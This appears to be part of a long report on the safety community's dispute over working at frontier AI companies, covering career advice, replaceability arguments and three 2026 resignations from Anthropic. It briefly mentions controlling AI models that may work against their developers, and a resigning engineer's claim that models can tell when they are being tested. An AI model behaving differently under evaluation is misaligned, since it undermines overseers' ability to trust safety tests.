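Former employees who own shares also have a reason to avoid damaging the company's value, regardless of what they have signed, though some still speak publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho publicly called the frontier AI companies overvalued and advised his old colleagues to sell when they could, while he still held about $700,000 in shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon still owned OpenAI equity from an earlier job when he resigned from Anthropic and warned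 that AI could kill everyone. Both men were willing to risk some of their own money. Former employees who stay silent to protect their shares rarely give interviews about it.

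## The safety community's dispute over working at AI companies

An engineer who fears what her company is building can ask the safety community for advice, but its members disagree about whether she should work there. 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at frontier AI companies alongside jobs at nonprofits and government institutes. Others in the community think anyone who takes such a job is helping to bring about a catastrophe, and they tell her to resign.

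Much of the dispute takes place on the forums of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. In a survey of forum users, quoted in a discussion of *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, only 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI development. About 60 per cent wanted a pause, either now or after a particular event, or wanted human-level AI never to be built. Yet a forum user called Agrippa, in *Agrippa's Shortform*, asked why they kept meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers". Another writer claimed that most of the movement's AI safety talent already works at Anthropic. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, had not checked this claim but thought it was roughly right, and responded that the rest of the movement may end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for the company.

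### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In a June 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought any of them might be a force for good, but was not sure. For people early in their careers, it expected the main benefit of working there to be skills, contacts and a reputation that they could later use to reduce risk. It thought speeding up AI in general was probably harmful, but many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm.

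80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be open to capabilities jobs. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. The replies contain useful arguments, but the survey can't show what most experts think, because 80,000 Hours picked people it knew to hold a range of views and half of them did not answer. The organisation has since run two more surveys.

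80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI's exit terms became public. It said events since the first version had made it more concerned about people working at these companies. The new version, published that August, changed the recommendation to "it's complicated", which was still in place in September 2026. 80,000 Hours now advises readers to avoid capabilities jobs, and jobs in areas such as marketing and sales, unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. But it still ranks some safety, security and policy jobs inside the companies among the most valuable anywhere.

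80,000 Hours also strengthened its warning about colleagues' influence. In 2023 it reported that some experts told people to assume their surroundings would affect them. An employee could come to think safety mattered less just because her colleagues did. But it added that this was becoming less of a concern because the companies were taking the risks more seriously. In the rewrite, it said only that a complete reversal of someone's views was unlikely, and it warned readers who thought a company was careless that they might come to take the risks less seriously themselves. It also said that most staff who praise their company's work are being honest, but that they are not a random sample, because people who believe in a company are more likely to work there.

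Before the rewrite, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the companies, had complained that 80,000 Hours' job board undercut the organisation's caution. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), he wrote that readers could click straight from a listing to a company's application page without seeing any warning. The jobs, which 80,000 Hours described as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, included IT support and prompt engineering. The organisation removed one listing after he wrote to it but defended the others, saying that even a job outside safety could be the best career step for some readers. A few months later, in the rewrite, it advised readers that they should probably avoid such jobs.

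### The case for being inside

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote there about how advanced AI might take power from humans. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He still decided to join, arguing that other companies would build the technology anyway and that a leading company can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study the most capable models, publish evidence that they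 are dangerous and lend weight to calls for regulation.

Carlsmith also answered the main objections to his decision.

| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good | He expects it to do more good, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks people can do good work inside a harmful organisation. |
| It is better to campaign for limits on AI from outside | Limits buy time, and someone has to use that time to make AI safe. Companies can also help to bring limits about. |
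| Anthropic already has too much of the safety community's talent | He accepts this cost. |
| He will be less free to speak | He agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there. |
| Colleagues and shares will change his views | He has already published his views. He will keep in touch with people who disagree and try to stay able to afford to leave. |
| People will trust Anthropic more because he joined | He has published his disagreements with the company. |

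He answers the first objection by saying that he likes the AI industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he points out that the comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which nobody knows. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly hurt its business. This weakens the case for joining, because he thinks the most important decision the company might face is whether to drop out of the race.

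Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safeguards against AI systems that may not be trustworthy, made a case for staying at a much worse employer. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it. Ten of its employees do take this seriously, but they have little influence. Any safeguard they introduce has to use few resources and make almost no work for their colleagues, who will otherwise get rid of it. The ten can also gather evidence of danger and do research. Shlegeris concluded that "ten is much better than zero".

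In the comments below the post, someone who appears to be Shlegeris wrote that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. He thought the argument for staying was weaker at Anthropic, where many people would already try to introduce reasonable safeguards. He had talked to many people who had left AI companies they found too careless, most of them because working there was very unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. So his argument for staying is strongest at the companies where these people are likely to be most miserable.

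Both men had an interest in the conclusion. Carlsmith was about to receive a salary and probably shares from Anthropic, and Redwood designs safeguards for roughly the situation that Shlegeris described.

### The case for staying out

Joe Rogero says that several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier AI company, and that he always answers "No". In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), he argues that most safety research at these companies makes it easier to keep building more powerful models, or provides an excuse for doing so, and leaves the hardest problems unsolved. He doesn't claim that the companies will force safety researchers to do capabilities work.

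He also doubts that an insider could raise the alarm at the right moment. A new employee probably won't see the most sensitive information. She can blow the whistle only once, and she may wait too long because no single event seems alarming enough to convince outsiders. He adds that anyone these companies would hire as a machine learning researcher could do good research elsewhere. His list of other places to work includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published his post.

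Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told employees to "wake up and quit". In 2016 she had wanted safety-minded people to join OpenAI, when it was small and they might have shaped its culture. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT came out, because OpenAI then had a valuable product and was in a race. In her view, these jobs do the most harm by limiting what people in the community are willing to say. Some have signed confidentiality agreements, some hope to work at an AI company one day, and others trust the judgement of friends who already do.

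Ellen has four objections, and he applies them to safety researchers as well as to people in capabilities work:

1. Safety researchers cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
2. Their methods also help companies to build better products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones.
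3. Competition changes what companies want. Managers can tell a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for, and she must obey or lose her job.
4. A visible safety team helps a company to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

His second objection fits the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models both easier to control and easier to sell. His evidence for the third is weaker. He had heard indirectly that Google was moving some of its safety researchers' hours to product work, but said he could not confirm it.

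These arguments rest on a disagreement about which problem people can solve. Elmore thinks that technical researchers won't make very powerful AI safe in time, but that governments could agree to halt its development, as they have agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A commenter on her post replied that a halt would be harder to achieve than any such treaty, because AI is enormously valuable to the economy as well as to armies. An engineer who agrees with Elmore has little reason to stay at an AI company, even on a good safety team. One who thinks a halt is very unlikely will care much more about who works inside the companies when AI becomes dangerous.

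### Would someone else do the same work?

The replaceability argument is that one engineer's departure changes little because the company will hire someone similar. One commenter on the post *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone, but still advised worried engineers to stay. The commenter argued that their replacements would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about the danger.

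The effect of an engineer's departure on capabilities work depends on whether the company can replace her and how good her replacement is.

| After she leaves, the company | Work it can expect in her place | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| hires someone who does 95 units | 95 | 5 |
| hires someone who does 80 units | 80 | 20 |
| has a 50 per cent chance of finding someone who does 80 units | 40 | 60 |
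| finds nobody | 0 | 100 |

If she does *q* units of work, her replacement would do *r*, and the company finds a replacement with probability *p*, then her departure reduces the work done by *q* − *pr*. People who use the replaceability argument usually assume something like the top row.

80,000 Hours thinks the argument is fairly weak, for reasons that point to the lower rows. If a company offered her the job, she is probably better at it than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of good people, so anyone who joins adds to the work that gets done. It thinks the effect is too hard to estimate to carry much weight, and adds that if she believes the work is harmful, she has a strong moral reason not to do it, even if someone else will.

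Her departure can also reduce output at other companies. Suppose her company hires a rival's engineer who does 90 units, and the rival replaces him with a newcomer to the field who does 70. Her company loses only 10 units, but the two companies' combined output falls by 30, from 190 to 160. People who worry about how fast the whole industry is moving should count the 30-unit loss.

One expert who answered the 2023 survey gave a different reason to think a single person matters little. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. But most of those authors did not work on the most capable models. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so one person made up about 1/770 of its staff, a share nearly eight times as large.

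Many people who make the replaceability argument think that an engineer's code is replaceable but her concern about safety is not. That could be true, since the company hires for skill and may not care whether new employees are worried about AI. But her concern is a reason to stay only if it changes something at work. Replaceability also applies to the job she would move to. If a nonprofit could hire someone almost as good, she would add less to safety work by leaving than she might hope.

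Elmore doesn't expect resignations to slow the companies much, even if the companies don't replace those who leave. She wants people to leave so that they can speak freely. Someone asked her why the companies paid these employees so much if they weren't really helping. Another participant suggested that the employees may do little for safety but still help build profitable AI. If so, losing them would hurt the companies more than Elmore expects, which would strengthen her case.

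### Can a few people change a company?

Shlegeris's scenario depends on ten people getting useful safeguards past colleagues who don't care about safeguards. A commenter called Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost any useful measure makes someone else's work harder. He said even monitoring how staff use the company's models would cause some inconvenience, though he thought the ten might get that adopted.

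They also disagreed about resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group of ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Ten people would be 1 per cent of a staff of 1,000, but Rohin thought they would get a smaller share of the computing power, perhaps 0.3 per cent, because their work would be less useful to the company than other research. He still thought they could do worthwhile safety research with that much. OpenAI's record supports his low estimate. The company publicly promised its superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but the team reportedly did not get it.

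The discussion raised other ways the ten could fail. The company might restrict information so that they never learned about the riskiest projects, or it might decide that people who worry about AI cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

Some evidence suggests that one AI company can influence the safety policies of others. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures. 80,000 Hours thinks this helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies the following year. Carlsmith notes, however, that companies can revise such policies, which limits how far anyone should rely on them.

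An engineer outside the safety team may be better placed to persuade colleagues that AI is dangerous. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that colleagues can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who warns of extinction, because worrying is that person's job, but may listen more carefully to a worried engineer who builds the models. The commenter thought safety-minded people should take capabilities jobs for this reason. But that engineer's work also brings the danger closer, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

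The company will influence her as well. In the discussion of Elmore's post, one participant suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone in a group, because any influence one member has on another is also influence the other receives. A newcomer among a thousand colleagues has good reason to expect to change more than they do.

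Value drift is hard to detect in oneself. Suppose an engineer joins a company thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and two years later she thinks it is 5 per cent. She may have seen safeguards work better than she expected, or she may have spent two years with people who never mention the subject. Either way, she will feel she has learned something. It would help to ask whether she can name the evidence that changed her mind, and whether that evidence would have persuaded her before she took the job. Carlsmith made that check easier by publishing his views in advance. He also refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might turn out to be right.

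Rogero cites Ngo as someone who saw firsthand how the companies can distort their employees' thinking. When Ngo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He still had doubts after about three years there, but people like him are the ones outsiders hear from. An employee whose views had drifted would probably say, perhaps correctly, that she had changed her mind for good reasons.

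The safety community can distort people's thinking too. Someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe may find it awkward to become less worried, particularly if she works for an organisation that raises money to prevent one.

### What happens when the worried people leave first

A company can become less cautious without anyone changing their mind if worried employees leave and less worried people replace them, an effect called evaporative cooling. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are deeply worried about catastrophe. If 60 of them resign and only 5 per cent of their replacements share the worry, the company has 43 worried employees, 40 who stayed and three who are new. Their share of the staff has fallen from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent.

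The loss could matter more than these numbers indicate. In Granovetter's model, all ten employees sign the letter only because one of them is willing to go first. If she has already resigned, nobody signs, even though the other nine haven't changed their opinions.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI during the wave of safety departures that Kokotajlo described in 2024. But it is hard to tell whether the departures made the company less cautious or people left because it had already become less cautious. The superalignment team's complaints suggest the second.

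Anyone who uses evaporative cooling as a reason to stay also needs to say when it would stop being one. The more reckless a company becomes, the more valuable its last few cautious employees seem, so the argument could keep an engineer there however bad things got. Shlegeris's reasoning works this way, since he thinks each safety-minded employee matters most where there are fewest. Carlsmith, however, says he would leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake, and he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as freely as he wanted.

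People who leave can also put pressure on a company from outside, as the former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did. Evaporative cooling therefore does the most harm when people leave quietly. The commenter who appears to be Shlegeris said that most of the people he had talked to had not directly criticised their old companies. Others in the discussion disputed the impression this gave, naming several former OpenAI employees who had criticised the company when they left or soon afterwards.

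Worried employees might have more influence by acting together than by resigning one at a time. The post's author, who had urged them to quit, also suggested in the comments that they strike or form a union. The commenter who had defended staying thought a strike would just get them fired at that point but might achieve something in a year or two.

### Calls to resign

Some critics address employees personally. When Carlsmith announced his move, Elmore replied "Sellout" on social media. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Shapira, she criticised several respected people in the safety community for selling out, including some who don't work for an AI company.

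The journalist Mordechai Rorvig had felt some understanding for Carlsmith after reading what seemed an anguished explanation of his decision. In *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*, Elmore says that her criticism of Carlsmith affected how Rorvig thought about the matter. Rorvig then published an interview with her, *The moral critic of the AI industry*. But he was covering the dispute as a journalist and could reconsider without giving anything up.

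Forum readers were less receptive. In one archive of the effective altruism forum, Elmore's post telling employees to quit has a score of 2, while Carlsmith's essay has 137. A commenter on the essay wrote that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" to justify a job that he knew, deep down, was wrong. At one point, 16 readers had marked that they disagreed with this comment and three that they agreed. Another reader wrote that someone could disagree with Carlsmith and still object to the claim that he was deceiving himself.

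The post asking employees to quit annoyed people for the same reason. One reader compared it to a Christian telling an atheist that he already believes in God and is only resisting, or an atheist telling a Christian the opposite. Such appeals assume that the right answer is obvious and that the other person is lying to himself, and often neither is true. Nobody who replied to that post or to Elmore's said the post had led them to resign.

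Public criticism probably has more effect on people who have not yet joined an AI company. They have no unvested shares to lose, and they may still care more about the safety community's opinion than about that of future colleagues. Criticism could backfire with current employees. 80,000 Hours advises them to keep in close contact with the safety community so that they don't absorb the company's views without noticing, but an employee whose old friends call her a henchman or a sellout may see less of them and more of her colleagues.

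People who campaign against the companies also suffer socially. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore wrote that because of her work for PauseAI, she had to leave her job and eventually lost "all the comforts of a community I loved". She had helped to organise effective altruism for ten years. An engineer who resigns and joins a campaign like hers could lose friends both at her old company and in the safety community.

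## Three departures from Anthropic in 2026

An OpenAI engineer who worries about safety can move to Anthropic, which seven people left OpenAI to found, but an Anthropic engineer has no similar option because Anthropic already has the strongest reputation for caution among the frontier AI companies. Before 2026, few people had quit Anthropic in public protest. Most such criticism had been of OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

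Three people who left Anthropic in 2026 published their reasons. Others left too, including Joe Benton, who quit within days of Jacob Coxon and urged the public to demand more openness from AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* (2026).

| | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon | Shaya Zarkesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Safety research | Capabilities work | Mostly capabilities work |
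| Left | 9 February | 8 September | Late August or early September |
| Time at Anthropic | Two years or slightly more | Four months | Just under two years |
| Vested Anthropic shares | Amount not public | None | Amount not public |
| Plans | Writing and poetry | A job at a nonprofit | None reported |

### Sharma's letter

Sharma moved to San Francisco to work on AI safety after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. He also developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into Anthropic's products. Agarwal (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* that in January 2026 Sharma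 co-wrote a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that some users were at risk of depending on it too heavily.

Sharma posted his resignation letter on social media on his last day and reprinted it later that week with a short note. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him, Anthropic and society at large to act on their values. People at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", he wrote, but he didn't say what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside.

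In a footnote, Sharma said he had discussed this further in two internal documents, one of them about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them but could not under his confidentiality agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had seen a serious failure or the ordinary compromises of a large company. He also thanked his colleagues warmly and said he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic, which makes a scandal seem less likely.

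Sharma did not mention money. If his shares vested over four years, as the finance chief's did, he gave up as much as half of his grant. Anthropic was worth $350 billion at the time, according to Elliott's *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*, and it listed nine months later at $1.5 trillion. Sharma couldn't have predicted that value in February, but he could see that the company was growing quickly.

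Sharma, who had already published a book of poems, hoped to explore a poetry degree, write, and do more coaching and group work. Elliott reported the degree as a firm plan, saying Sharma was taking one. In a separate post, Sharma said he would move back to the United Kingdom and "become invisible for a period of time", according to Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*.

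Sharma did not move to other safety work when he left Anthropic, so the field lost a researcher. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, said Sharma's work had been critical in helping Anthropic and other companies reach a much higher level of safety. This praise also suggests how much his departure could set back safety work. Someone who fears a company's models may be pleased if it can't replace a capabilities engineer who leaves, but should be sorry if Anthropic can't replace Sharma. Sharma might reply that his writing will help too, since he thinks poetry has something essential to contribute to how people develop technology.

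### Ridicule and sympathy

Much of the press found the letter funny. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* accused him of "extreme vagueposting" and ended by wishing him luck with his poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called it one of the wackiest resignation letters anyone would ever read. Both made fun of his footnote recommending a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can't Hack It*, complained that he gave "zero specifics".

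Others were kinder. *A coincidence that felt consequential* (The South First, 2026) described the letter as a moral resignation rather than a whistleblower's document, because Sharma lamented the situation without accusing anyone. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, reshared it. A reader of Sharma's later note thanked him for being brave enough to walk away.

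The critics had a point, because when the head of a safety team warns that the world is in peril, people will want to know what he has seen. But some of the detail the critics wanted was in documents he was not free to publish. He could still have given a general opinion of Anthropic's priorities, as Jan Leike did of OpenAI's when he left, and it is unclear why he said so little.

Because the letter was vague, readers could also find specific claims in it that Sharma hadn't made. He described pressure across the organisation and listed his defences against bioterrorism among his achievements, but Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that he had described constant pressure on the safety team and cited concerns about bioterrorism.

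Anthropic did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication. In his note, Sharma wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so much interest, or the invitations from podcasts and news programmes. He then began the period of silence he had planned.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British graduate of Cambridge, had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It is close to the centre of capabilities work, so his position was very different from Sharma's.

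When he resigned, he wrote on social media that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. According to the posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first.

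He also asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is the replaceability argument. He wanted them to call for different conditions instead. According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he was optimistic that the companies could coordinate, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

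The next day Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they could tell when someone was testing them. His claim that neither company was acting responsibly is consistent with this if he meant that the race itself was irresponsible, however carefully Anthropic ran it. He was not reporting misconduct, though he had been there for only four months and may not have seen much of how the company made safety decisions.

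Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He would have reached the six-month cliff in early November, about two weeks before the company listed on the stock market. If his grant vested over four years, an eighth of it would have vested then. He could have stayed quiet for two months, received those shares, and then published the same posts.

He gave up the whole grant, but he probably lost less than a longer-serving colleague would have. Shares granted in 2024 had risen enormously by the listing, while his had only a few months to rise. He also kept his OpenAI shares, which may have made it easier to give up his Anthropic grant. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from increasing Anthropic's valuation. He still stood to gain from OpenAI's success, but he was calling for a slowdown that could hurt both companies.

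### What happened to Coxon afterwards

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported his claim that AI developers think their technology could kill everyone. Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of promoting such fears to make their products seem powerful. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who gave up his stake in Anthropic just before a record listing, though he could be sincere but wrong about the danger.

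Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered Huamani's requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

On 5 October Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI. He called the companies extremely reckless and said nobody knew how to stop models from developing goals of their own, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). His proposal was more cautious, that some kind of slowdown among the leading companies might be needed.

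A month later, at Stanford University, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he still had them because "I like money, bro." People ridiculed him on social media. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that within days he had promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any. Investors had reportedly just valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so the gift could be large, but he has to sell the shares first.

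A public resignation can raise the standard people hold someone to. Coxon had given up every Anthropic share he might have earned, yet people mocked him for keeping shares he had earned elsewhere. Most of his former colleagues at Anthropic became multimillionaires when the company listed, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), and very few of them had to explain in public their plans for the money.

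On the day of the listing, Coxon was outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that develops its own successors. He told the news agency AFP that he had been "very surprised by everything". The AFP reporter thought the attention had taken a toll and noticed that he occasionally stared into space. Coxon said he felt fine and was more frightened about the state of the world than troubled by his own life.

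More than two months after resigning, he planned to join a nonprofit but had not named one. AFP's English report in The Standard mentions safety research as a possibility, while its French report in Boursorama mentions forecasting research. The French version fits better with what he says in both reports. He would prefer to do safety research, but he thinks there isn't enough time for it and that only political action will slow the companies down. Campaigning for such action would count as safety work, but it would use little of what he knows about training models.

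### Zarkesh and the mission

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He first worked on training models to operate computers through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He dated his letter 26 November 2026, about three months after he quit, though press reports say he published it on 1 December.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, wrote that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He still thought its founders had sincerely believed that the people building very powerful AI should understand the danger and be willing to make sacrifices to avoid it. He had joined for much the same reason, but came to think the belief itself was causing trouble.

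Someone who thinks Anthropic will behave better than its competitors has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. According to Zarkesh, this makes it easier to compromise on safety when caution would let a competitor overtake. He said Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

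He gave two examples of safety policies that he thought Anthropic had dropped because of competition. It removed its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to stop offering customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store their exchanges with its models.

This seems to contradict Coxon, who had seen no compromise of safety. But Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, says Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026, before Coxon arrived. The two men may also have meant different things, since Coxon was talking about what he had seen at work and Zarkesh about the company's policies over several years.

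Zarkesh also praised Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation, and its recent decisions to let outside evaluators work inside the company, delay its next large training run, and move many capabilities researchers to safety. He still thought the company had done more harm than good by speeding up the race and making cooperation with OpenAI and China harder.

### How distrust of competitors justifies speed

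Zarkesh mainly argues that Anthropic's case for speed depends on a low opinion of its competitors. He wrote that the "more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors", the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds.

The argument is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose an Anthropic engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 20 per cent chance if OpenAI does. Anthropic has a 40 per cent chance of being first. If it pushes harder, that rises to 60 per cent, but the faster race leaves less time for safety work and adds 1 percentage point to the risk. If OpenAI also pushes harder, Anthropic's chance falls back to 40 per cent and the risk rises by another point.

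| Risk she expects if OpenAI is first | Neither pushes | Only Anthropic pushes | Only OpenAI pushes | Both push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 16 | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| 13 per cent | 11.8 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

*The figures in the last four columns are her estimates of the overall risk, in per cent.*

In the top row, she wants Anthropic to push whether or not OpenAI does. If OpenAI holds back, pushing lowers the risk from 16 to 15 per cent, and if OpenAI pushes, it lowers the risk from 19 to 18. But OpenAI's engineers may have the same opinion of Anthropic. By her own estimate, the risk is 18 per cent if both companies push, compared with 16 if neither does.

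In the bottom row she thinks better of OpenAI, and now she wants Anthropic to hold back in either case, although nothing about Anthropic or its technology has changed. In general, she will favour pushing when *d*(*b* − *a*) is greater than *c*, where *a* is the risk when Anthropic is first, *b* is the risk when OpenAI is first, *d* is how much pushing raises Anthropic's chance of being first, and *c* is the risk that pushing adds. Here, OpenAI has to seem at least 5 percentage points more dangerous than Anthropic before pushing makes sense.

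The same reasoning can keep her in her job. If the world is safer with Anthropic ahead, her resignation makes it slightly more dangerous by slowing Anthropic down. She might feel guilty about making models more powerful at a company she considered reckless, but at Anthropic she can regard the same work as protecting people from OpenAI. A large salary from a safety nonprofit would not change this, because she isn't staying for the money.

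Zarkesh thought the belief also protected people's opinion of themselves. He wrote that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He had been proud of his own work and found the possibility "deeply unsettling". That possibility was harder to avoid when he thought better of Anthropic's competitors.

### Other accounts of Anthropic's mission

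Coxon had described Anthropic similarly two months earlier, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press comment, another former employee said many staff thought it responsible for the company to acquire more power because they believed they were building AI for everyone's benefit.

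Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic from 2022 to 2023, describes a similar appeal in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He recalls telling a co-founder, while deciding whether to join, that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov thinks that was when he decided to join. He was writing from memory more than three years later and warned readers not to treat his experience as typical.

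A recruiter also asked Vendrov if he wanted to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. A pledge like this can make it hard to separate the mission from the money. By the New York Times's figures, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in October 2024 and left after 22 months would have given up about $36 million at the listing price. If she had pledged two-thirds, about $24 million of that would have gone to charity had she stayed. She could feel selfish for leaving, even though she would also be giving up about $12 million of her own.

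Zarkesh joined that month and left after about that long. The size of his grant is not public, but a typical 2024 recruit in his position would have kept shares worth about $30 million, so he could probably afford to leave without another job.

Anthropic's leaders have also been openly hostile to OpenAI. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, chief executive Dario Amodei told colleagues that a political donation by OpenAI's president was "evil" and compared competitors to tobacco companies. These remarks support Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic distrusts its competitors, but they don't show that the distrust is unfair or that people at Anthropic hold on to it to justify moving fast.

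### Doubts about Zarkesh's account

OpenAI's exit agreements and its treatment of the superalignment team gave people reasons to distrust it. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article on the letter, quotes Zarkesh as saying that OpenAI's attitude to some risks had frightened him too. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman.

Zarkesh changed his opinion of OpenAI partly because it decided in November to publish figures on how well its models predict text, which AI companies usually keep secret. Companies could use such figures to agree on a pace of development. Zarkesh called the decision "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no promise that others would do the same. But he acknowledged that OpenAI might expect such an agreement to help it compete, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The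 decision therefore need not persuade someone who distrusts OpenAI.

Amodei has defended Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt the leader's safety practices. Zarkesh replied that Anthropic can't lead by example if it has alienated the companies it wants to influence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reported the same argument. In 80,000 Hours' view, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were already competitors. Some safety practices can apparently spread without much trust, though Zarkesh may be right about the future.

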